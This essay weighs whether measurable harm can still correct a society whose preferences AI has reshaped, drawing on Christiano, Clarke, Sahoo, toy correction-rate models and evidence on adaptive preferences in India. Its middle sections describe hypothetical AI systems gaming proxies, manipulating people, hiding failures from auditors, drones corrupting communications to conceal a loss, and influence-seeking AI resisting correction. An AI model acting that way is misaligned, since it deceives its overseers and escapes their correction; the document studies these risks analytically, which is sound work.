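# Whether measurable harm can still correct a society whose preferences AI has shaped

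## What is the argument, and what is it meant to answer?

Much of the early writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerned a sudden takeover, in which a capable system quickly overpowers its makers. More recent accounts describe a slow decline. AI systems do the jobs people give them, most of which involve raising some number, and over years or decades the pursuit of those numbers changes how people live, what they believe and what they want. In one version, people's wants shift so far that hardly anyone objects to the outcome, so society has no reason to reverse it. Preference shaping is this change in what people want or accept, whether or not anyone intends it.

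A fairly natural reply is that people tend to change course after enough illness, hunger, lost savings and lost wars, whatever they had learned to like. People also differ, and some leave or keep to older ways. The dispute is over whether these facts are enough to stop a bad state of affairs from becoming permanent.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Most versions of the slow account go back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their developers intend. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways the world could go wrong if that attempt fails. Part II is about influence-seeking AI, systems that act to gain or keep power, including by resisting correction. Part I, "You get what you measure", starts from a more ordinary problem.

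It is easier to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him decide whether she would bring about the kind of society he hopes for. A persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, because votes are easy to count and come soon. Helping Bob decide offers no such measure, so it requires understanding the question. Christiano gives other examples. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help a person live well, and easier to increase wealth on paper than to increase someone's real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the easier goal in each pair. Machine learning, in which a program improves by adjusting itself against a score, widens the gap between the easier and harder goals because it lets people search through vastly more strategies than they could try by hand, but only where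 a score exists.

In Christiano's account, people will try to use this power by giving AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the things they care about. The proxies will work well enough for a time. Eventually, though, companies will raise profits mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and investors who want to improve the world will be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have. Police forces will reduce complaints by suppressing them, and legislation will come with increasingly convincing stories about the problems it solves. Human reasoning, which has so far been the main force steering society, will lose influence to manipulation that keeps improving through trial and error.

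The scenario includes attempts at correction. When people notice that a proxy has gone wrong, they improve it and forbid the worst abuses. Eventually the system grows too complex for people to judge unaided, and machines that pursue some measurable goal take over the repairs. Many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, and populist movements push for reform without knowing what to change. States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided, partly because people really are getting richer. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

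Christiano argues that competition favours measurable goals, because organisations that pursue them succeed more often and so come to control a growing share of resources. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under his post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021) that pursuing such goals is an advantage only where success depends on people who judge by those measures. Where success depends on reality, he argued, a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain. Christiano replied that long-term survival and earnings are measurable goals too, and that firms are good at connecting them to their short-term targets. Both seem to accept that real-world results constrain organisations. It is still unclear whether that constraint favours anything the rest of us care about, since a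 firm can survive for a long time by manipulating its customers.

In the same exchange, Christiano clarified that his concern is with humans' relative influence over the very long term, so they might benefit enormously from automated reasoning and still lose. This is relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence over society shrinks.

### Why the loss has to be permanent

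Part I does not end in extinction, at least not directly, so it is not clearly an existential catastrophe, which means the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Sam Clarke (2020) pointed out in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that the story therefore depends on lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse. A terrible century followed by a recovery would not be an existential catastrophe.

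Clarke found the original thin on this point and proposed five mechanisms, assuming that AI already does a very large share of the economy's work and that nobody has worked out how to make it pursue goals that are hard to measure. One is short-term incentives combined with a collective action problem, where each actor gains by carrying on even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. A police chief may realise that a predictive algorithm is biased against people of colour, but the algorithm is cheap, the department has a crime target, and dropping the tool would hurt the chief's figures and career. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that it isn't clear people would, on reflection, prefer more crime and only human bias. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. Another mechanism is regulatory capture, in which those who profit from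 the systems work to keep regulators off them, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019. A third is genuine ambiguity about whether anything is wrong. Climate scientists reached a consensus on human-caused warming only in the 1990s, and Clarke thinks this probably delayed action. With AI, the doubt would be harder to settle because the official figures would look great.

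The remaining two are dependency and opposition. Clarke illustrates dependency with farming, which on one contested reading of the skeletal evidence made human life worse for thousands of years. A community that had farmed for several generations could not go back to foraging, since it had too many people to feed and had probably lost the skills. Opposition means that whoever has gained influence acts to keep it. The Māori were the only people in New Zealand in 1769, and at first they gained from trade with the British. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future, which they had secured partly by breaking land agreements, by confiscation and by war.

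In his summary, Clarke says that dependency and opposition together make the loss permanent rather than just long, but he treats them less equally in his discussion. When he discusses opposition, he asks whether people wouldn't eventually accept the sacrifices a proper repair would require, and he treats dependency as one of the things that determine how large those sacrifices are. If people would accept them, the main reason for the loss being permanent is opposition, and perhaps influence-seeking AI in particular.

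The historical cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Clarke picked them for having the mechanisms at work. He calls them far from decisive, and he also notes that the irreversible part of climate change is a matter of physics. Part of the work he leaves to others is to look for episodes in which the same mechanisms were present and lock-in did not follow. Such episodes would support the case for self-correction.

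A commenter in the exchange between Ngo and Christiano raised the same worry by asking why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones later. Christiano answered that the problem might be too hard, or that a large but badly directed effort might fail, but his main reason was that change would be speeding up. Serious money might arrive only five to ten years before growth became explosive. When people tried to replace the systems, they might fail, or everything might look fine to them because they could no longer perceive the world accurately or act in it.

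Clarke also leaves open how bad the permanent state would be. He lists four possibilities. In one, humans slowly die out, much as insect species do now. In another, they live free of disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive and unrewarding virtual worlds. In the other two, the world is better than the present one, and the loss is that humans get to use or direct so little of the future. Christiano seems to have had one of these better worlds in mind. A world like that may not contain much suffering, which is a problem for anyone who hopes suffering will alert people that something is wrong.

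### When the standards change too

In a gentler form of opposition that Clarke describes, AI systems might change people's values and their view of the world so that nobody tries to take influence back. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) builds its argument on this possibility. It starts from work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that used to require them. Sahoo thinks losing influence over culture is the most dangerous of these because it also keeps people from noticing the loss.

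He describes three ways AI could displace people from their own culture. It can produce the stories, images and music that people pay attention to. It can determine which of them spread, as recommendation algorithms already do. And it can replace the friends, mentors and debate opponents who help people work out what they value. He uses the term "memetic capture" for when these displacements have gone so far that culture no longer mainly responds to human preferences or serves human flourishing, and people can no longer see that this has happened.

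The argument centers on what Sahoo calls the reflexivity problem. People judge a cultural change by standards they took from their culture. If the change alters those standards, it may never produce the feeling of loss that would lead anyone to resist. Suppose that children grow up with AI companions as their normal company and come to prize patience and constant availability above the friction of human friendship. Their grandparents would see a loss, but they would see an improvement. Better information would not change their judgment, because they would not be mistaken about any fact of how they live. Sahoo concludes that consumer boycotts, public consultations and elections cannot be relied on here, since they all depend on people objecting, and that safeguards have to be in place before the change occurs.

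The reflexivity problem is a stronger claim than the corresponding part of Christiano's story, in which many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong and lack only a clear target. Under the reflexivity problem, people may lose even that vague sense. This also explains why the majority's contentment would prove nothing, which makes the argument very hard to answer from inside a culture.

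The evidence for this is thin, though. Sahoo's nearest precedent is social media in the 2010s, where he holds that recommendation algorithms radicalised politics and eroded trust. But he also says that harmful deployment continued *despite evidence of harm*, which means people noticed the harm and institutions failed to act. That failure is serious, but it isn't an example of a loss that nobody can perceive.

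He also makes two concessions. The first is that people can in principle recognise their own economic and political disempowerment, because they notice when they cannot find work or afford necessities, and when their votes stop counting. The second, drawn from the study of cultural evolution, is that practices which harm the people who follow them tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that sustain them. He calls this a weak but real guardrail, and argues that AI weakens it by producing and spreading culture faster than societies can learn to resist harmful patterns.

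The first concession is in some tension with another part of his case. Sahoo argues that a captured culture yields bad politics, which yields bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and deepens the capture. If so, the damage spreads from culture, where it is hidden, to wages and government, where by his own account people can recognise it. He could answer that by then people would get their explanation of the damage from the captured culture, so they would recognise the loss but blame the wrong thing. That is a good answer, but it concerns what people believe about the cause of the damage rather than what they want.

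### The counterargument

The reply to all this can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some outcomes get worse whatever people want. A famine kills people who have come to admire fasting as surely as it kills anyone else.
2. Societies react when such outcomes get worse. The worsening acts as a correction trigger: it leads people or institutions to change course.
3. Variety, holdouts and exit keep objectors in being. Some people disagree with the majority, some communities keep their own ways while the society around them changes (these are the holdouts), and some people leave for places that work differently.
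4. Therefore preference shaping cannot by itself make a bad state permanent.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single source seems to state all of it. *What failure looks like is not an existential risk* (2024), a reply to Christiano, makes a similar argument. In the discussion beneath it, one participant expected that societies could ban harmful uses of AI, especially if enough people understood the threat. Another doubted this, citing deepfakes, which look hard to ban although almost everyone dislikes them, and online polarisation, to which society is reacting without much effect. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also supports the second and third premises, objecting that gradual scenarios include the feedback that reinforces a harm but omit the feedback that opposes it.

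The conclusion is only that contentment alone could not make a bad state permanent. This is consistent with preference shaping doing great damage for a long time, since a correction that comes after three generations is still a correction. It is also consistent with preference shaping making a bad state permanent in combination with something else, such as force. The argument directly answers the pure form of the reflexivity problem because it does not require the majority to dislike its situation on cultural grounds. It requires only that the situation eventually harms them in a way they can't help minding, or takes away their ability to keep it going.

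The premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Premise 1 is that *some* outcomes are independent of what people want. The argument also requires that the bad state in question make one of those outcomes worse, and a society that has lost its say over the future while its members live long and comfortable lives may be a counterexample. Premise 2 supports the conclusion only if the reaction addresses the right cause at least some of the time. A society that reacts to every crop failure by persecuting a minority does nothing to correct the problem. Premise 3 supports it only if the objectors can do something. A few dissenting villages preserve a valuable alternative that others might copy one day, but they could survive without anyone else's situation ever changing.

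### Wants, beliefs and measures

AI might alter what people want, what they believe, or how harm is measured. These are easy to confuse, but the counterargument fares very differently against each. In a town where the water is making children ill, the parents might come to regard sickly children as normal and stop minding, which would be a change in their wants. They might instead mind very much but blame the school meals, in which case their wants are intact and they hold a false belief. Or the clinic might start to count fewer conditions as illness, so that its figures improve while the children get no better. This last case is capture of a measure, in which someone makes a figure look good without the improvement it is meant to show.

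Premise 1 addresses only the change in wants. The children are ill whether or not anyone minds, and if the illness is bad enough, there will be too few healthy adults to run the town. False beliefs can undermine premise 2 because people who notice a harm may still fail to correct it. Captured measures can undermine the same premise by keeping people from noticing the harm at all, at least when it is too spread out for any one person to see. A parent knows that her own child is ill, but she doesn't know the rate of illness in the next district unless someone counts honestly.

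Under this division, the two sources of the worry describe different problems. Sahoo's reflexivity problem is about what people want, while Christiano's *What failure looks like* is largely about beliefs and measures. In Christiano's account, investors still want to do good and wrongly think they are doing it, and citizens still want safety while the police hide their failures. An argument that fully answers Sahoo could therefore leave most of Christiano's Part I unanswered.

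Christiano later illustrated this in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a story in which nearly all of the counterargument holds. He imagines a society that handles AI more competently than he expects. People can't follow what the machines are doing, so they judge by results and fix what goes wrong. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it brought in no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications to hide the loss. After each failure, people penalise the systems for the deception and add more auditors, cameras and satellites. Everyone becomes healthier and happier by every available measure, and nobody has to persuade them to want less. Then the machinery that detects problems fails all at once, without any report showing it, and humans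 end up either dead or powerless.

Ngo and Christiano argued at length over whether measures would fail in this way, without settling the question. Ngo distinguished the cheap feedback that developers use to train a system from the slower, more expensive checks that people can make once it is in use, such as looking at what it has done over a year. He thought the system would have no tendency to game those later checks because it never trained on them, so people could use them to find out that something was wrong. Christiano expected little gap between the training feedback and the later checks. He argued that developers want systems that pass the later checks and will select for them, and that a system that has learned to produce what looks good to a human after a month may well go on to produce what looks good after two years. He gave about even odds that consequences over horizons long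 enough to be useful would be too expensive to train on.

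## What has to happen before a bad outcome changes a society's course?

In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig moved to California to work for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his doctor told him to lose weight. A few years earlier he had invented the simplex method, a procedure for maximising or minimising a quantity within linear constraints, and he decided to let a computer choose his food. Dantzig recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990) that the trouble with a diet is always being hungry, so he had the computer maximise fullness while keeping him under 1,500 calories a day. He had no figures for fullness, so he used each food's weight minus the weight of its water.

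The first menu was odd but plausible, except that it called for 500 gallons of vinegar. His wife Anne laughed, and he went looking for the mistake. His data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so his formula counted every extra gallon as making him fuller. He removed vinegar from the list. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He stirred four of them into a cup of hot water, spat out the brine and set a limit of three. The next menu called for two pounds of bran, and after he limited the bran, he got one with two pounds of molasses. Anne then took the ideas she liked from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

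Dry weight was a proxy for fullness, and it failed badly, but the only harm was one mouthful of salt water. The LessWrong post *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* uses the episode as a historical precedent against the first part of Christiano's story, arguing that people with a powerful new method soon find out where it produces nonsense.

Several things made this correction unusually easy. The people who ran the calculation would have suffered from its error themselves. The computer only recommended drinking the vinegar, so they could reject the recommendation before anyone followed it. An AI system that acts on its own conclusions doesn't give people that chance. The error was also enormous. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a retelling with AI in mind, adds that wrong results can be much less vivid than these, with flaws that are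 not obvious.

Dantzig asked his doctor why the official nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The safeguard was therefore partly people's taste, which preference shaping can change. If Dantzig had liked the taste of brine, he might not have discovered the mistake until much later, when it affected his blood pressure.

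### Six steps

In a whole society, different people do the work that the Dantzigs did in one household, and any of them may fail to do it. For a bad outcome to change a society's course, six things have to happen:

1. The loss occurs.
2. Someone records it.
3. The public learns of it.
4. People count it as bad.
5. They blame the right cause.
6. Those who object have the power to act.

This breakdown was devised for this argument, but it resembles earlier ones. In the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes how an injury becomes a legal dispute. The injured person has to recognise the injury (naming), hold someone responsible (blaming) and ask that party for a remedy (claiming). *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (Diamond, 2003) sorts the failures of groups similarly. A group may fail to anticipate a problem,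 fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail.

The counterargument needs every one of the six steps. The table shows which of them changed wants, changed beliefs and captured measures could break.

| Step | Changed wants | Changed beliefs | Captured measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss occurs | No | No | No |
| Someone records it | Indirectly: few people count what nobody minds | Yes: a doctor who does not suspect a disease will not test for it | Yes |
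| The public learns of it | Indirectly: there is little demand for the news | Yes: people may dismiss an honest report as false | Yes: a flattering headline figure can crowd out an honest one |
| People count it as bad | Yes | Yes: they may think it normal or unavoidable | Yes: comparison with a worse baseline makes a loss look like a gain |
| They blame the right cause | Indirectly: people are slow to blame something they love | Yes | Yes: without the right figures nobody can tell the suspects apart |
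| Objectors have the power to act | Indirectly: people who do not want a say may give it away | Yes: people who think resistance hopeless do not organise | Indirectly: courts and regulators often need figures before they can act |

Only the occurrence of the loss is plainly out of reach of all three, at least for some kinds of loss. Shaping can cause a loss by changing what people do, as cigarette advertising did, but it can't make the resulting lung cancer go away. Other losses consist of not getting what one wants. A man who has stopped wanting friends may not see it as a loss when they drift away. So the first row of the table holds for death, illness, hunger and the like, but not for everything people might regret.

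Felstiner and colleagues describe shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and assumed that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of the work. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when the workers came to see their condition as a problem. They presumably wanted to breathe easily all along, but accepted breathlessness as part of the job. Their acceptance was closer to a false belief than to an adaptive preference, a want that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Such a belief can change when a person learns that it is false. Felstiner and colleagues also note that people who tolerate an injury may simply have failed to perceive it, and that others may have deliberately kept them from perceiving it.

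According to Jedlička, how a society responds to a new technology depends less on the objective state of affairs than on how people interpret it. The standard example is a bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe that a bank is failing, withdraw their money and make it fail. This both weakens and supports the counterargument, because people may not react to a real loss if they interpret it as something else, but they can also react to a loss that has not happened yet, as Dantzig did with the vinegar. The six steps describe how a society corrects itself after suffering harm. This is slower than reacting to warnings, but it is the route that matters if everyone has missed them.

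### What a weak step costs

A small model shows how the steps combine. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that in any given year each step has a chance of 0.9, given that the steps before it have succeeded, and that a correction happens in the first year in which all six succeed. The chance of this in any one year is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

When something has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the average wait for it is 1/*p* years, so here it is about 2 years. Now suppose that AI reshapes people's wants so thoroughly that the chance of their counting the loss as bad drops to 0.2. The yearly chance of a correction becomes

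0.9⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.12,

and the average wait rises to about 8.5 years. Six and a half more years of a serious harm is a lot, and it still ends.

In real chains of this kind, most cases drop out at some point. For *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981), Miller and Sarat surveyed 5,147 American households by telephone about mid-sized problems from the previous three years, such as faulty goods, unpaid debts and bad landlords. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim against the party responsible, 103 involved a lawyer and 50 led to a court filing. Many disputes ended without going to court, however. About 68 per cent of the people who made a claim got at least part of what they asked for, so nearly half of all grievances ended in some redress. Miller and Sarat concluded that Americans are quite ready to assert themselves when the stakes are substantial.

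Grievances about discrimination went differently. Only 294 in 1,000 led to a claim, and 42 per cent of those claims won anything, which leaves about 12 grievances in 100 with any redress. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone unfairly refused a job needs to find another job more than she needs to file a claim, that victims may blame themselves, and that people who complain get a name as troublemakers. (The closeness of these results to 0.53 and 0.12 is an accident. They are shares of grievances over several years, and the model's figures are yearly chances.)

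The survey starts from grievances, so it can't show how many people were injured without noticing. Felstiner and colleagues think that most of the attrition happens early, partly because people don't notice their injuries. They say this is hard to study because a researcher looking for shipyard workers who are sick without knowing it has to ask about symptoms, and the questions may alert the workers.

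The model also assumes that all six steps must succeed in the same year, with no progress carried over from earlier years. Societies do keep some progress, though. A disease that doctors described last year is usually still in the textbooks this year. If the steps instead happen in order, at most one a year, and each stays done, the total wait is the sum of the waits for each step. When every step has a 0.9 chance of success each year, the average wait is about 6.7 years. If one step's chance is 0.2, it is about 10.6 years. A reshaped preference therefore lengthens the wait by somewhat more than half in this version, compared with more than quadrupling it in the first. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much a society forgets between attempts.

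Drug withdrawals give some idea of how long correction takes. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or manufacturers took off the market between 1953 and 2013. The median time was 8 years from launch to the first published report of an adverse reaction, 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal anywhere, and 18 years from launch to withdrawal. (Medians of the parts need not sum to the median of the whole.) For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4, 3 and 10 years. When the first report came sooner, withdrawal did not follow it any faster, so better recording seems to have done little to speed up the later steps.

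These are long delays for a field that employs trained people to look for harm. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier study by the same team, found that Sweden withdrew phenobarbital in 1985, 56 years after the first reported death from it in 1929. Not every such delay is a failure, because a dangerous drug may still do more good than harm. But both studies leave out harmful drugs that are still on sale, so the typical wait is probably longer than the medians suggest. Correction was also patchy, as 179 of the 462 drugs left the market in only one country.

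### Delay and erasure

All of these cases delay a correction. Erasing it would mean reducing its chance to zero. If the yearly chance stays above some fixed positive number, however small, a correction will eventually come with probability 1. To erase it by changing only what people want, AI would have to leave nobody who counts the loss as bad, or nobody whose objection could ever have any effect. This restates the counterargument's conclusion, which is strong as long as people can safely wait.

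They may not be able to. While a society waits, the harm might kill everyone, or influence-seeking AI might gain enough power to block any repair. One can treat this as a race. Let *c* be the yearly rate at which a correction arrives and *h* the yearly rate at which something irreversible happens. In any short stretch of time the chances of the two events are in proportion to *c* and *h*, so the probability that the correction comes first is

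*c* / (*c* + *h*).

Take *h* = 0.02, which means that the irreversible event would take 50 years to arrive on average. Using the model's yearly chances as rates gives the following results. (This is slightly rough. An exact conversion would turn the 0.96 into 0.97 and leave the 0.86 alone.)

| Case | *c* | Average wait for a correction, in years | Chance that it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at 0.9 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.96 |
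| One step at 0.2 | 0.12 | 8.5 | 0.86 |
| Two steps at 0.2 | 0.026 | 38 | 0.57 |
| An arbitrary low rate | 0.01 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Three steps at 0.2 | 0.006 | 171 | 0.23 |

If reshaping what people want weakens only their judgement that a loss is bad, the chance that society changes course falls by ten percentage points. For that chance to fall to 50% with the other steps at 0.9, the probability of people judging the loss bad would have to drop to about 0.03. Much smaller reductions have the same effect when they are spread across several steps. A population that half accepts its losses, half misunderstands them and keeps poor records of them is less likely to change course than one that has come to love a single harm but still handles the other steps well.

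The answer is just as sensitive to *h*. If irreversible change arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, the healthy chain finishes before it with probability 0.73, and the chain with one reshaped step does so with probability 0.37. Christiano doubted that people would repair things later mainly because change would be speeding up, which amounts to expecting a high *h*. Two people who accept the same account of the six steps could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much time a society will have, and this may explain some of the disagreement over whether societies correct themselves.

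Whether a very slow correction rate counts as lock-in depends on the definition. According to *What is lock-in?*, the philosopher William MacAskill uses the word for a situation in which one ideology or value system takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. A state with a correction rate of 0.001 a year might qualify, even though somebody would be likely to reverse it within a few thousand years. If lock-in instead means that nobody can reverse the state any more, this case is only a very long delay. With *h* at 0.02, the two definitions hardly differ in practice, because such a slow correction would come first only about 5 per cent of the time.

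### Where the model is too simple

The six steps are not independent. A company whose AI assistants answer most people's questions could affect what the public learns, what it objects to and whom it blames, all at once. But within a single year, dependence can make it more likely that all six steps succeed. If each has a 0.9 chance and they tend to succeed together, as they might after a disaster nobody could overlook, their joint chance could be as high as 0.9, compared with 0.53 if they were independent.

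Dependence between years is more worrying. The average wait of 8.5 years assumes that each year's chance of correction is independent of earlier years. But a figure of 0.12 might instead express uncertainty about what sort of society this is, with a 12 per cent chance that it corrects at once and an 88 per cent chance that it never does, however long the wait.

The rates also change over time. As harm accumulates, more people have a sick relative or an empty bank account, which should raise the chance of a reaction. Failed attempts can lower it. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) reports a computer simulation in which people facing a responsive authority kept up conventional protest, while repeated failure led protesters to give up or turn radical. This is only a simulation, but if the rate does fall, a correction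 may never come. For example, if the yearly chance of a correction starts at 0.12 and shrinks by a tenth every year, it never reaches zero, but the probability that the correction never comes is roughly 0.3, even if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. A delay can therefore turn into erasure without any step failing completely.

Finally, the model starts from a loss large enough to notice, but a slow decline may never prompt anyone to act. Diamond mentions soil, where rain leaches away nutrients that farmers cannot see. He also argues that large swings can hide a slow bad trend, according to a summary of his later book *Collapse* in a Carleton College course outline, *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005). If harvests vary by 10 per cent with the weather and the underlying yield falls by half a per cent a year, no single year will look alarming, even though nearly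 a fifth of the yield will be gone after forty years.

Kasirzadeh (2025) uses the boiling frog as a metaphor for AI harms that build up in this way. Jedlička criticises this scenario, along with other gradual ones, because he finds it implausible that a society would fail to reflect on its own condition for so long. He may well be right about a society that keeps good records. A farmer who only compares this harvest with the last one will miss a decline that forty years of accurate figures would show. People can recognise a fast disaster without figures, but they mostly need them to recognise a slow one, so capturing the measure does far more damage when the disaster is slow.

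## Can people be led to accept a loss, or to blame the wrong cause?

Even a recorded and published loss will change nothing if people regard it as normal or blame the wrong party for it. Philosophers and development economists have studied acceptance, largely among poor women in India. Political scientists have studied blame among voters in democracies and in the news that autocrats broadcast.

### Wants that shrink

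In the fable, a fox that cannot reach a bunch of grapes concludes that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster took this as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The person comes to want something less without deciding to. This differs from a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have, and from someone who learns by trying grapes that she dislikes them. Elster thought that one could tell adaptation from learning by what happens when the option comes back within reach, because only the person who had adapted would start to want it again.

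The fable is a slightly awkward example of adapted wants, since whether grapes are sour is a question of fact. Elster separates adapted wants from rationalisation, in which a person changes a belief rather than a want, like a man who misses a promotion and decides that his superiors fear his ability.

Many of the best-known cases mix the two. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes several women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought all along that the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women have to put up with it. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and she neither protested nor, apparently, saw this as a wrong. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, severely malnourished women with no reliable clean water did not consider themselves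 malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Vasanti still wished not to be hurt, and the women in Andhra Pradesh did not know how poor their health and living conditions were. Jayamma comes closest to Elster's fox, although Nussbaum also attributes her silence to a belief that nothing about her pay could change.

Such beliefs can change fairly quickly. After a government consciousness-raising programme reached the villagers in Andhra Pradesh, they began to press the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They kept flies off their food and washed more often, and Nussbaum reports that they would not choose to go back. Their discontent rose as their lives improved, so a government judging the programme by their satisfaction might have called it a failure.

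This is encouraging because it suggests that acceptance can be reversed, but it is also evidence against the claim that harm by itself makes people react. The women had been hungry for a long time without protesting, and a visit from outsiders changed their minds. If all potential visitors had shared the women's view of what is normal, it is hard to see what would have started the protest.

The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains why such acceptance is common. People who see no way to improve their circumstances avoid disappointment by wanting less, and they learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Sen also argues that severe inequalities often last because the people they disadvantage come to think them legitimate and so help sustain them. In his view, acceptance doesn't make the deprivation less real, so an underfed person is badly off whether or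 not she minds. This is roughly the first premise of the counterargument.

Sen also thinks perceptions can change sharply when women enter politics or paid work, and he cites two studies that show when work has this effect. Zarina Bhatty found that most of the women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad had more money to spend and more say over spending it, and that they understood what their work was worth to their families. Maria Mies studied lace makers in Narsapur whose products sold on the world market. Employers recruited them as housewives with spare time, the women did not regard lacemaking as proper work, and they could not bargain for a fair wage. Both groups earned money, but only the cigarette makers expected better treatment because of it.

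### Sick people who report that they are well

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. Sen later made one of the results famous. According to *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001), 45.6 per cent of the widowers but only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, and no widow chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to be worse fed and in worse health than other people, so they should have reported more illness than the men.

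The result rests on what people told an interviewer, and a medical examination of the same widows would have made it much stronger. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) point out in *Morbidity in India since 1944* that in Indian health surveys the person who answers may not be the person who is ill. If relatives answered for some of the widows in Singur, the 2.5 per cent may partly reflect their families' inattention rather than the widows' own acceptance.

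Sen also compares Indian states. Kerala had nearly universal literacy among the young and a life expectancy of about 74 years, the highest in India. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness, even among people of the same age. People in Bihar had short lives, poor schools and poor medical services, but the state had one of the lowest rates of reported illness. In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen adds that Americans report more illness than Keralans do, disease by disease. Anyone who relied on self-reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three places and the United States the sickest.

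He thinks this is because schooling and doctors teach people which conditions are treatable. Someone who grows up around a lot of disease, with little medical care, may think a preventable symptom is a normal part of life. He makes an exception for pain and other sensations, about which nobody can overrule the patient.

Keralans have continued to report more illness than Indians overall. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* (2024), they reported 112 illnesses per thousand people in 1995, 370 in 2014 and 294 in 2018, compared with 56, 106 and 79 nationally. The difference doesn't seem to depend much on how the question was worded. Early national surveys counted people as ill if they could not carry on their normal activities, and later ones counted any departure from a state of well-being, but Srinivasan and colleagues found Kerala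 well above the national average and Bihar well below it throughout.

But a comparison of states is weak evidence about individuals. If deprivation makes people overlook illness, poor and uneducated Indians should report less of it than their richer neighbours. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a national survey from the first half of 2014 and found the opposite: people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. They cite an earlier analysis by Subramanian and others, in which people with no formal education were about 2.5 times as likely as the most educated to report having been sick in the previous fifteen days. A study within Kerala, however, found that the households that spent most were 41 per cent more likely to report an illness than those that spent least, though its author suspected that easier access to care was inflating the difference.

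Both sets of findings can be true at once. Suppose 40 in 100 poor people are ill and half of them report it, while 15 in 100 rich people are ill and 80 per cent of them report it. A surveyor would record 20 cases among the poor and 12 among the rich. The poor still report more illness, but the gap shrinks from 25 cases to 8. The order of the groups would reverse, as it does between Bihar and Kerala, only if underreporting were much more severe or the states differed in some other way.

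Medical tests confirm the underreporting. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same individuals, and found that the reports substantially understated both. But hypertension often has no symptoms, so many people who didn't report it probably didn't know they had it, rather than having accepted it. The Indian evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about widows. Deprivation reduces complaint considerably, partly by keeping people ignorant, but in most of these data the people who are worse off still complain more.

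### Deaths as a measure

One response is to measure death rates instead of asking people how they feel. Sen (1998) argues for this in *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure*. People value being alive for its own sake, and they need to be alive to do anything else they value. Death rates also tend to correlate with things that are harder to measure, such as the quality of medical care and basic education, and they can reveal inequalities between groups that average income conceals. They have a further advantage in the dispute over preference shaping, because making people more content does not directly lower death rates.

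Sen's own work on women shows that such figures can reveal a great deal and that people can still ignore them for a long time. In the 1980s, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men. India had about 93, even though women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and care. Sen calculated that at the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women and China about 38 million more. India's ratio had also fallen, from 97.2 women per 100 men in 1901 to 93.5 in 1981.

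For eighty years, India's census takers recorded a growing deficit of women. Sex ratios depend on more than deaths, but Sen took the falling ratio of women to men as one of several signs that women were falling further behind. The deficit could keep growing without anyone hiding the figures. Female disadvantage in mortality was most striking among children, and the relatives who divided the food and decided when to call a doctor often followed a custom they thought proper. India's overall death rate fell a great deal over the same period, so a reader who looked only at the total would have seen steady progress.

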